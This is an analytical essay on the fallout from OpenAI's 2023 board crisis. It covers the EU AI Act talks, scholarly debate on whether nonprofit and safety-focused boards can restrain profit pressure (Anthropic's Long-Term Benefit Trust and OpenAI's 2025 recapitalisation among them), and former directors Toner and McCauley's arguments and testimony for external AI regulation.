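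The talks had started to recover before Altman's dismissal. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, said that when the Parliament's team walked out he would have put the Act's chances at no more than 10 percent. By Wednesday 15 November, two days before the dismissal, his estimate was back to 50 percent, according to an IAPP report from a conference in Brussels. Spain was already mediating with the governments that had objected. Benifei said the same day that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the details to a future AI body, though he did not want to delegate them.

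The main participants had also taken their positions earlier. The Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June. In October Tudorache said of the Parliament's text on these models, "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears" (Euronews 2023). The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records Anna Christmann of the German economy ministry telling a parliamentary committee on 15 November that the government's position was "very clear". The government wanted to distinguish between developing a model and applying it, with transparency rules for development. The three governments repeated that distinction in their paper three days later.

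France, Germany and Italy did not quickly abandon their position as the crisis unfolded. When the December trilogue opened, Eunews still described their opposition to Spain's tiered approach as the real hurdle. Wissing's remarks a week later suggest that Germany accepted a compromise without changing its mind.

The Parliament did well in the deal compared with the deadlock of mid-November, because it secured binding duties and a separate tier, but it lost ground compared with the plan that negotiators were discussing before the revolt. In October they had considered having independent auditors regularly check the most capable models, whereas the Act lets developers carry out the required testing themselves. If the crisis had discredited self-governance in the eyes of the negotiators, they should have been keener to keep provisions such as independent checks.

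A simpler explanation for the agreement is that time was short and both sides had something to gain from a compromise. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December and the Parliament faced elections in June 2024, so failure could have delayed the law by a year or more. The Parliament kept its tiers, and the three governments got a code of practice and lighter duties than the Parliament had wanted. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the final version "perfectly manageable".

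Research on the Act also emphasises other influences. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) discusses Macron's open lobbying for companies such as Mistral, and pressure from large technology companies and a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI. Haziyev attributes the tiered rules to disputes between France and Germany, rooted in their different political and economic traditions.

No participant is known to have said that the OpenAI crisis changed a government's position. Trilogues take place behind closed doors, so the crisis may have helped someone win an argument in private, but the public record shows only that politicians used it to support positions they already held.

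OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a much clearer effect on the Act than the 2023 crisis did. The EU had by then been working on the law for more than a year. IAPP describes the launch as the outside event that most influenced the negotiations, because it prompted legislators to cover general-purpose AI and foundation models.

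## Did the crisis discredit nonprofit and safety-minded boards?

Charities controlled large companies long before OpenAI existed, and Anthropic also has a board meant to weigh safety against profit. Whether the November 2023 crisis counts against such boards depends on why OpenAI's directors lost. Some scholars blame the structure, which gave the board no leverage over the employees and the supplier it depended on. Others blame the way these directors handled Sam Altman's removal, and some investors and commentators blamed their beliefs about AI risk. Toby Ord suggested that the board had used its power as intended and that the power turned out to be worth very little. These explanations lead to different predictions about other companies, and some of those predictions can be checked.

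### Staff and suppliers who could leave

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the most detailed case against the structure, building on a theory about public companies by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their theory, when a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, a bidder who plans to adopt it can offer shareholders a high price. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the practice have little reason to refuse. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the practice before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and their remedies take power away from shareholders.

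OpenAI's founders had done that too, but the chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people:

1. Advanced AI requires scarce researchers and a great deal of computing power.
2. A start-up can't pay for all this in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in equity.
3. Equity gives employees and suppliers much the same interest in profit, and the same appetite for risk, as shareholders.
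4. Unlike most shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving or by withdrawing what they supply.
5. Rules that insulate the board from shareholders do nothing about this threat.

The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. The charity had no comparable group on its side because, as Fried and Reiter note, all its employees had moved to the subsidiary.

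If this argument is right, a better-prepared board would probably have lost too. Any developer that pays its staff in equity and gets its computing power from an investor would face the same pressure, whatever its legal form. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI seriously endangers society shouldn't rely on private arrangements, but it describes its account of the five days as speculative. Equity gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but that doesn't prove it was why they signed the letter. Some may have thought he was better for the mission, or followed their colleagues.

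The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the crisis. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) argued that developers need so much investment that even creative structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. Tallarita also thought a board would be little use in the worst case, because it is too late for directors to "pull the plug" once an AI system is uncontrollable. He thought corporate governance might help for a while, but that it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda).

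Tallarita's point about timing would hold even if a board won every fight with its investors. But it assumes that directors would fail to act on earlier warnings, and a regulator could also fail to act on them.

### A workable structure, badly used

The law professors Hwang and Lund (2025) are much more favourable to the structure in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. Ordinary companies rely on shareholders to stop managers from serving themselves. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so standard theory suggests that managers will run it badly, yet many nonprofit businesses do well. Hwang and Lund think a sincere purpose can partly replace shareholder oversight by giving managers a direction, attracting people who will work hard for less pay, and making employees more willing to object when the leadership goes astray.

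In their account, OpenAI's mission helped it recruit people from better-paying companies such as Google and Facebook. Commitment to that mission then led employees to resist when the board endangered the organisation. Their resistance was the structure's own check on bad directors, and it worked.

Hwang and Lund attribute the directors' decision to fire Altman largely to personal friction. The board felt excluded after Altman met investors in the Middle East. Sutskever felt slighted when the company promoted a colleague to his level. Altman feared that Toner's paper praising Anthropic could cause trouble with competition regulators, and he wanted an apology for it. Hwang and Lund think the board had little more than "bruised egos" to justify the firing. That seems too dismissive, since WilmerHale found a real breakdown in trust, and the former directors later gave a more serious account of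 their reasons.

The staff letter fits both this argument and the one about superstakeholders. Employees would have wanted OpenAI to survive whether they cared only about the mission or only about their shares. Hwang and Lund compare OpenAI with Amazon, where more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Amazon refused. Hwang and Lund infer that employees can defend a purpose more effectively where there are no shareholders to satisfy.

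But OpenAI's employees were asking for something its investors also wanted, while the Amazon employees were asking their company to give up revenue and were a tiny fraction of its workforce. Better evidence would be a case in which a nonprofit's staff forced it to give up profit for its mission. Hwang and Lund acknowledge that pressure from employees can also do harm.

Their theory implies that nonprofits elsewhere should be able to control successful businesses for a long time. It also allows that a better-prepared board could have won.

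### Directors who feared AI

Several of the directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing an AI catastrophe. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, written during the crisis, described some of these ties. Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to effective altruism, gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years. One of the foundation's executives, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board, and his seat later went to Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that supports the movement's projects. The article assumed that the directors who dismissed Altman believed they were protecting humanity, and it didn't suggest that any of these ties were improper.

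Writing in The Information while Altman was still out, Khosla argued that OpenAI's directors had misapplied their "religion" of effective altruism and might have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone. He said the best companies follow the vision of founders who have risked everything, while directors with impressive titles may think they understand innovation when they don't. He conceded that founders sometimes do harm but thought the good ones were worth the risk. As an investor in OpenAI, he had a financial interest in the outcome. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* made a similar accusation in its title.

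This explanation holds only if the directors' beliefs caused the dismissal, and the evidence for that is weak. Shear and WilmerHale both suggested that the cause was not a dispute over safety. The independent directors also needed Sutskever's vote, and he was reportedly motivated by a personal grievance as well as worries about safety.

Self-appointed directors can cause similar trouble even if they have no views on AI. Fried and Reiter's main comparison is with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The announcement set off boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice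 cream in Israel permanently.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board failed in the same two ways. The directors endangered the investors' money, and Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded leaders, left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter blame the directors' lack of accountability to investors, whatever the directors' motives. Two companies are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes. Still, the comparison makes it harder to treat effective altruism as essential to such failures.

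### A power that was worth little

In *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, Ord said that if the board was "fundamentally powerless", it was useful to learn that it couldn't fire Altman. People who had trusted the board's power to dismiss him had a reason to worry less about OpenAI. After the board tried and failed, outsiders knew not to rely on that power. Ord didn't explain why this was an improvement, but outsiders who know this safeguard is weak can look for another.

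Wade and Bach supported part of this argument by comparing the directors to judges, who have to apply the law as it stands. People who dislike a ruling should try to change the law, not blame the judge.

Ord's view is compatible with the superstakeholder argument, which explains why the board's power was so weak. It conflicts more with Hwang and Lund's account. If the directors lost only because they acted for poor reasons and failed to explain themselves, they may have had real power and wasted it. Ord's view suggests that outsiders should put little trust in the formal powers of any such board until it has used them against the company's commercial interests.

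The Ben & Jerry's case also lends this some support. For more than four years, Unilever and everyone else involved had acted as if the brand's independent directors answered to nobody. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that made the chair and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned when the new owner required them to sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former independent directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

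### The Danish foundations

Denmark offers evidence that nonprofit control of companies can work. It has roughly 1,400 enterprise foundations, which are nonprofits that own or control businesses. According to figures cited by Hwang and Lund, they account for 5 to 10 percent of the country's economic activity, more than 70 percent of its stock market value and about half of its research and development. In a 2013 working paper, Steen Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, two leading researchers on foundation-owned companies, found that these companies performed as well as investor-owned ones.

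*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws two further findings from this field. Some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps, and the companies flourish when those directors identify strongly with their role as "virtual owners". OpenAI had little such separation in 2023, when half of the charity's directors were also company executives.

A nonprofit foundation can have firm control of a company, as at the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The foundation's holding company owns about 28 percent of the capital but has about 77 percent of the votes, according to Silicon Canals, so other shareholders can't outvote it. The foundation's charter also forbids it to sell the shares that carry most of those votes.

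But the foundation has little reason to fight them. Fried and Reiter point out that it exists partly to give Novo Nordisk a stable basis for its business, and otherwise to fund medical research, diabetes hospitals and humanitarian work. It needs dividends to do this. The Carlsberg Foundation likewise spends its dividends from the brewer on scientific research. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, could require it to give up a profitable product.

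Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, discuss OpenAI alongside Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg as examples of nonprofit control. They separate nonprofits that own a business for its income from those that own one to control what it does, a distinction that Fried and Reiter use to set OpenAI apart. The Danish record supports Hwang and Lund's general case because it shows that self-appointed boards can oversee large companies competently for decades. But Thomsen and Hansmann's result concerns company performance, so it can't show whether a foundation could make its company sacrifice a large profit against the wishes of staff and investors.

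### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a closer comparison, since its mission can conflict with profit. Several months before the crisis at OpenAI, it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their successors in consultation with the company, and have no financial stake in it. Anthropic later enlarged its board from five to seven directors, and by April 2026 the trust had appointed four of them. One is Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and shareholder, so the trust's appointees are not all outsiders.

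Fried and Reiter describe several limits on the trust. It is entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions but cannot veto them. Some board decisions may need the support of either five of the seven directors or a particular director chosen by investors. Most importantly, a large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this provision a "kill switch", while Anthropic's advisers call it a "failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large the majority must be, though its advisers say the requirement grows over time.

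Fried and Reiter think investors' power to remove trustees makes a repeat of OpenAI's crisis much less likely, partly because trustees who know they can be removed will avoid provoking a fight. They acknowledge that this power also makes the trust less able to protect the mission. Hwang and Lund find it ironic that people who left OpenAI because they feared profit would override safety chose a structure less able to prevent that. The company and long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders are unlikely to sue them for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

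The trust's record offers some evidence against Khosla. Its first five trustees were largely aligned with effective altruism, yet they caused no public crisis. But the evidence is weak, because the trustees had less power than OpenAI's directors and worked with founders who shared many of their concerns. Two of the five had left without being replaced by the time *Amoral Drift* appeared, and in January 2026 there were three trustees, only one from the original group.

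If the superstakeholder argument is right, we would expect commercial pressure to weaken Anthropic's restraint gradually, without a boardroom fight. In February 2026 Anthropic relaxed its policy of pausing work on a model it classed as dangerous, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. By then the trust had the right to choose most of the board. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition, so the change is better evidence for the general worry about commercial pressure than for the specific claim about employees and suppliers.

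Anthropic then filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). A listing could make it easier for investors to use their power over the trust. The seven founders each owned slightly less than 2 percent of the company in early 2026, and together they might be able to block a vote against the trustees, but selling new shares would dilute their stakes.

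As of late 2026, the trustees and investors do not appear to have confronted each other openly. That may mean the trust works, or that the trustees have never tried to stop anything investors badly wanted. Ord's question about OpenAI's board therefore remains unanswered for Anthropic's board.

### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

Government oversight, as well as a board, can protect a charity's purpose. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that a charity that owns profit-making companies must still meet the requirements of state nonprofit law and its federal tax exemption. If OpenAI failed to do so, its subsidiaries could put their own profits ahead of the charity's purpose. They consider it imperative that some government authority remain alert, because so much money is involved and the public has an interest in the charity.

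In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the charity would keep a significant stake in the business but lose control of it. Investors were pressing for change, and SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on profits. In the open letter Not for Private Gain (April 2025), a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Both officials had authority over the charity because OpenAI operates mainly in California and is incorporated in Delaware.

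In May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. It told employees that it had changed the plan after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general, who would have had to approve the loss of control. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. Microsoft received 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees received the remaining 47 percent.

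Fried and Reiter set out the conditions on which the attorneys general agreed not to object:

- The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore the interests of shareholders.
- The foundation keeps a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. A foundation director who is not on the company's board must chair it.
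- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

The attorneys general thus preserved the charity's formal control, which OpenAI had been ready to give up. Their safety conditions are also more explicit than a general duty to the mission. But the attorneys general let OpenAI remove the cap on profits, which was the change SoftBank had wanted.

It is much less clear that they preserved what the board lost in 2023. The directors had formal control then too, but lost because employees could leave and Microsoft would hire them. Employees still own shares, now without a cap on their value, and could still find work elsewhere. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of departures to discourage the current directors from slowing the company down. Altman sits on the foundation's board, and all but one of its members also sit on the company's board. Critics quoted in The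 Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* contrast this with the fully independent board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

The attorneys general succeeded partly because OpenAI needed their consent to a transaction that took months to arrange, whereas nobody needed their permission to offer Altman and his colleagues jobs over a weekend. The attorneys general can still intervene if the foundation neglects its mission, and Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, thinks they could in theory force it to put public benefit ahead of profit. Tallarita has warned, however, that state attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police charities properly. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge how well the new safeguard works, because OpenAI has not published the full powers of the safety and security committee.

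## May 2024 onward: former OpenAI directors argue for regulation

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the directors who resigned when Altman returned, said little publicly about his dismissal for several months. On 26 May 2024 they published an article in The Economist arguing that AI companies cannot govern themselves. Commentators had been making that argument since November 2023, but Toner and McCauley had taken part in the dismissal, casting two of the four votes against Altman.

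### The argument in The Economist

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's approach could be a model for responsible AI development. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, where a nonprofit board had a mandate to uphold the mission.
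2. The board tried to carry out that mandate and failed.
3. It failed because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", which other AI companies also face.
4. Governments must therefore start building effective rules now.

The first premise extends the argument from one company to the whole industry, because if self-governance failed where it was most likely to succeed, that would be evidence against it at other companies too.

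Toner and McCauley stood by Altman's dismissal. They wrote that his later return to the board and the departure of senior safety-focused staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance". Mashable quoted their conclusion that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", however good the intentions.

The third premise is the weakest, because much of the former directors' complaint was about Altman himself. They accused him of resisting board oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", and The Decoder took their main criticism to be that he had the wrong personality for the job. If he was the problem, a different chief executive might have made the structure work, and the episode tells us little about Anthropic or Google. The directors' conclusion about all AI companies depends on money having been the problem, in which case replacing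 Altman would have changed much less. But the details Toner gave two days later were mostly about Altman.

### What Toner said had gone wrong

In an interview on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner alleged that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said she couldn't share every example, but gave four:

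- The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- He repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.
- After Toner co-wrote the paper that praised Anthropic's approach, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

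Toner said that in October 2023, two executives told the directors that they couldn't trust Altman either. According to her, the executives used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents. She added that they had since tried to play down what they said.

This account fits WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust. It also explains why the directors warned almost nobody except their lawyers: they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything. So the failure to prepare Microsoft and the staff, which looked like incompetence in November, was at least partly deliberate, though it may still have been a mistake. The need for secrecy before the vote does not explain why the directors gave employees so little reason for the dismissal afterwards.

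Toner gave several reasons for the staff's revolt. She said employees had heard that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately with a new board of his choosing. Some were about to make a lot of money by selling their shares. Others loved their teams or did not want to lose their jobs, and those with bad experiences of Altman were afraid to oppose him.

The case for generalizing from OpenAI to other companies may be stronger if it rests on how boards get information. Toner described the chief executive as the board's "main conduit" to the company. Most boards depend on management in this way, because directors have other jobs and see only part of what happens. A chief executive who wants to launch a product has a reason to leave out awkward facts, even if he is more honest than Toner believed Altman to be. This argument does not require proof that profit motivated Altman.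 It also suggests that it would help to have overseers who can find out what a company is doing without relying on its chief executive.

### The new board's reply

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied in The Economist on 30 May. They rejected the former directors' account and pointed to the WilmerHale review, which they had overseen. The law firm had conducted dozens of interviews, including with Toner and McCauley, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They stressed its finding that safety concerns had not led to Altman's dismissal. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, Kachwala reported for Reuters in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*.

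They also played down the launch of ChatGPT, writing that OpenAI had released it as a research project and built it on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable point about how important the launch seemed at the time, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the board.

Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man. The old board had said that Altman was not candid, and Toner's examples were about candour. It had never said it dismissed him over an immediate safety problem. Marcus complained that the reply left out WilmerHale's finding about a breakdown in trust and never used the word "candour". He also thought the new directors had missed an obvious connection, since a board that cannot trust its chief executive may not hear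 about a safety problem until it is too late.

Marcus was right that the finding about safety does not answer an accusation of dishonesty. But he went too far in saying that Taylor and Summers had not addressed trust at all, because calling Altman "highly forthcoming" is a claim about his candour. That claim is weak evidence of how candid he was before his dismissal, since a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong reason to keep his new directors informed.

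The review does not settle who was right about Altman, either. OpenAI published only a summary, according to which the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and McCauley can cite the first finding, and Taylor and Summers can cite the second. Marcus inferred from the breakdown in trust that Altman's behaviour must have contributed to it, which is plausible, but the summary gives no cause for the breakdown.

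Taylor and Summers disagreed with Toner and McCauley much less about regulation than about Altman's honesty, the decision to dismiss him and OpenAI's record since then. They wrote that they agreed AI needs effective regulation, and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject with governments.

It is easy to agree on regulation when nobody has to specify the rules. In *Helen Toner*, a TIME profile by Perrigo (2024), Toner said that most AI companies claimed to welcome regulation, but that she had noticed more industry lobbying against it. She had expected this, since companies find more to object to once a rule becomes concrete.

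OpenAI's public position has since become more specific. In 2026 the company called for mandatory national regulation, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, much of which resembles what Toner had been asking for. But it gave a different reason, arguing that the use of AI to speed up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", an argument that does not depend on the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

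### What Toner wanted governments to do

Toner had started making proposals a few weeks before the Economist article, in a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver. She argued that AI companies should have to tell the public what they are building, what their systems can do and how they manage the risks. She said outside auditors should check their work so that the companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*. She also wanted companies to report incidents such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, so that others could learn from them as investigators learn from plane crashes.

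In the May interview she was more moderate than her reputation suggested. She saw no need for the government to regulate how Spotify picks songs, and she thought society would largely adapt to AI voice scams. She thought existing agencies could deal with AI in banking, cars and discrimination cases, given enough staff and some adjustments to their powers. New rules might be necessary for the most advanced systems, but she hadn't seen a policy that "absolutely nails it", partly because experts disagree so much about where the technology is going.

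She also warned that policymakers could "really mess things up" if they did not understand AI or talk to the companies. She proposed including the companies in policy discussions without letting them make up most of the participants, and making sure that independent groups could afford to take part. In September she told Perrigo that she did not endorse any particular bill and hoped that governments would try different approaches and change the ones that did not work.

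Her fullest list came on 17 September 2024, when she appeared before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee with three former employees of AI companies. In Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, she said that OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She asked Congress for six measures:

1. **Disclosure.** Developers of high-stakes systems would have to share information about training data, tests of capabilities and safety, risk management, use of models inside the company and real-world incidents. Congress could begin by writing into law the reporting requirements that the executive branch was then developing.
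2. **Research.** Federal agencies would fund work on measuring AI systems and making them safe.
3. **Audits.** The law would require independent audits of some systems, and a federal authority could license the auditors.
4. **Whistleblowers.** Employees would have clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing law did not cover.
5. **Expertise.** The government would hire technical staff more easily and fund the agencies that need them.
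6. **Liability.** Congress would clarify who is responsible when AI causes harm, so that developers and the businesses using their systems have a reason to take care.

Most of these measures deal with the information problem. Disclosure, audits and protected whistleblowers would each let outsiders learn about a company without relying on its chief executive. Toner described auditors as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, because a company can show them confidential material that it would not publish. The measures would not have kept Altman out of OpenAI or stopped its staff from leaving for Microsoft.

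The list leaves most decisions about models with the companies. Toner did not ask Congress to require licences for training models or government approval before release, though she praised the subcommittee's leaders for their own framework, which went further. She wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight to introduce as systems advanced. As a starting point, she suggested "if-then commitments", in which a company promises specific precautions if its model shows a specific dangerous ability. Her examples were the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She was willing to borrow from these policies, provided that the government could eventually enforce something like them.

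Toner also told the senators that the science of measuring AI risks was "extremely immature" and that no neutral method existed for settling disagreements between experts. This was a difficulty for her own plan, because an auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised but would struggle to judge whether the tests were good enough. Companies argued that regulation was premature because the science was immature, and Toner replied that this had not stopped them from building and selling the systems.

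### Evidence of commercial pressure

When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Toner to explain her remark about fragile guardrails, she gave two examples (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). The first involved a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review deployments of products that used OpenAI's models. Early on, Microsoft was planning a major launch and released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. The second example happened after Toner had left. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o voice assistant a day before a Google event, and people inside the company later said they had not been able to fully carry out their safety commitments.

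The first example supports her claim about profit better than Altman's dismissal does, because a business partner with a product to launch bypassed an existing safety process. However, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that the model in India did not pose a huge risk and that her concern was the precedent. Toner knew of the second example only through public reports.

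Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's assurance to the Senate that OpenAI conducts extensive testing and brings in outside experts before it releases a system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the description could be called accurate but left open how much testing was enough and who decided. A company could keep the same written promise by consulting its safety team from the start of a project or by handing the team a nearly finished product a couple of weeks before the deadline. She had also heard people at several companies ask for external rules that would help them resist the pressure to move quickly.

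That answer makes her case less dramatic and more useful, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having lied to the Senate. A company can keep to the wording of its commitments while the people who interpret them are also responsible for launching products and raising money.

By 2025 Toner had become more precise about whistleblowers. In the *Helen Toner* episode of The Cognitive Revolution, she pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal behaviour, whereas much of what worries AI employees is legal. A rule that protects anyone with a concern would be too vague for employees and make it hard for companies to protect trade secrets. She suggested requiring each developer to write a safety and security plan and publish it or give it to the government. An employee could then report that the company was not following its plan, which is much easier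 to determine than whether it is taking too much risk.

In September 2025, after becoming interim head of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Helen Toner told Axios that many people on different sides of AI policy could support transparency (*Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, 2025). She said Congress could start without passing a law, by calling executives to testify about what they were building and which risks they were measuring. She thought companies brought real technical knowledge to Washington but had different incentives from the public. Their lobbyists also often seemed to describe the technology differently from their researchers.

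### The former directors as witnesses

In early May 2026, a jury in Oakland watched video depositions in which Toner and McCauley repeated their account. Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, was suing the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission.

According to the Daily Journal, Toner repeated under oath that the board had learned about ChatGPT through social media, and said she "was used to" the board not being informed. McCauley said the nonprofit structure had depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise sharply.

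McCauley also testified that the failure of OpenAI's internal governance was a reason for stronger government regulation of advanced AI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. If everything comes down to one chief executive when the public good is at stake, she said, "that's very suboptimal". Her argument is close to the accountability argument of November 2023.

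McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, and Toner, who joined in 2021, are good witnesses to what the board did and did not hear. They were in a position to know whether the claim about ChatGPT was true, and Taylor and Summers did not deny it when they replied. McCauley also had first-hand knowledge of one of the alleged lies, because it was about her. She testified that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner removed.

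The former directors are weaker witnesses to life inside the company. Toner acknowledged on The Cognitive Revolution that directors are not in the best position to describe its culture, and their accusations about that culture relied heavily on what executives had told them. Her evidence was weaker still when it came from the press. In May 2024 she said that the start-up investor Y Combinator had earlier fired Altman, but its co-founder Paul Graham denied this, saying it had told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

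Other testimony supports part of their account. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, told the court that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Because both had complained about Altman before the board acted, their testimony confirms that the directors did not invent the complaints, but it is not an independent check on whether the complaints were fair. Both also now run companies that compete with OpenAI.

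Toner and McCauley have an obvious interest in how people remember the crisis, because their handling of the dismissal matters much less if the pressure for profit would have defeated any board. But Toner has made several statements that do not help her side. She conceded that Altman's description of OpenAI's testing could be accurate. In her deposition she said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. In 2025 she also said it was "totally false" that a letter about the Q* breakthrough had prompted the dismissal, although leaving that story alone could have made her look like a defender of humanity.

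Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to checking their claims. Toner explained in 2025 that directors have continuing duties of secrecy that former employees do not, and that lawyers could use small inconsistencies between her public statements against her. She said she was not hiding any shocking secret, only more detail of the same kind. That may be true, but the public has not seen all the evidence the board relied on or the full WilmerHale report.

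The trial of Musk's claims against OpenAI did not resolve whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman, and the jury did not have to decide that question. The claims concerned what OpenAI owed to its charitable mission and to Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The judge had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek.

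Serving on the board also gave Toner and McCauley no special knowledge of whether a government auditor would do better. An auditor would depend on the company for documents and explanations, much as the directors did. But Congress could make it an offence to mislead the auditor, whereas OpenAI's directors could only threaten Altman with dismissal.

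## 2024: how separate OpenAI controversies became one case against voluntary safety

In the two weeks before The Economist published Toner and McCauley's article, the leaders of OpenAI's best-known safety team left, Vox published the company's harsh exit agreements, and the actress Scarlett Johansson accused the company of imitating her voice. More complaints followed in June and July. By August, former employees were using OpenAI's record to argue for a California law that would make some voluntary safety commitments binding. The evidence is much stronger for some of these complaints than for others, and some have little to do with safety.

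### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. Both men left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups.

Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the models. They emphasized testing models already in development much more than theoretical work for future ones. Researchers disagree in good faith about which is more useful, so closing the team does not by itself prove that OpenAI cared less about safety.

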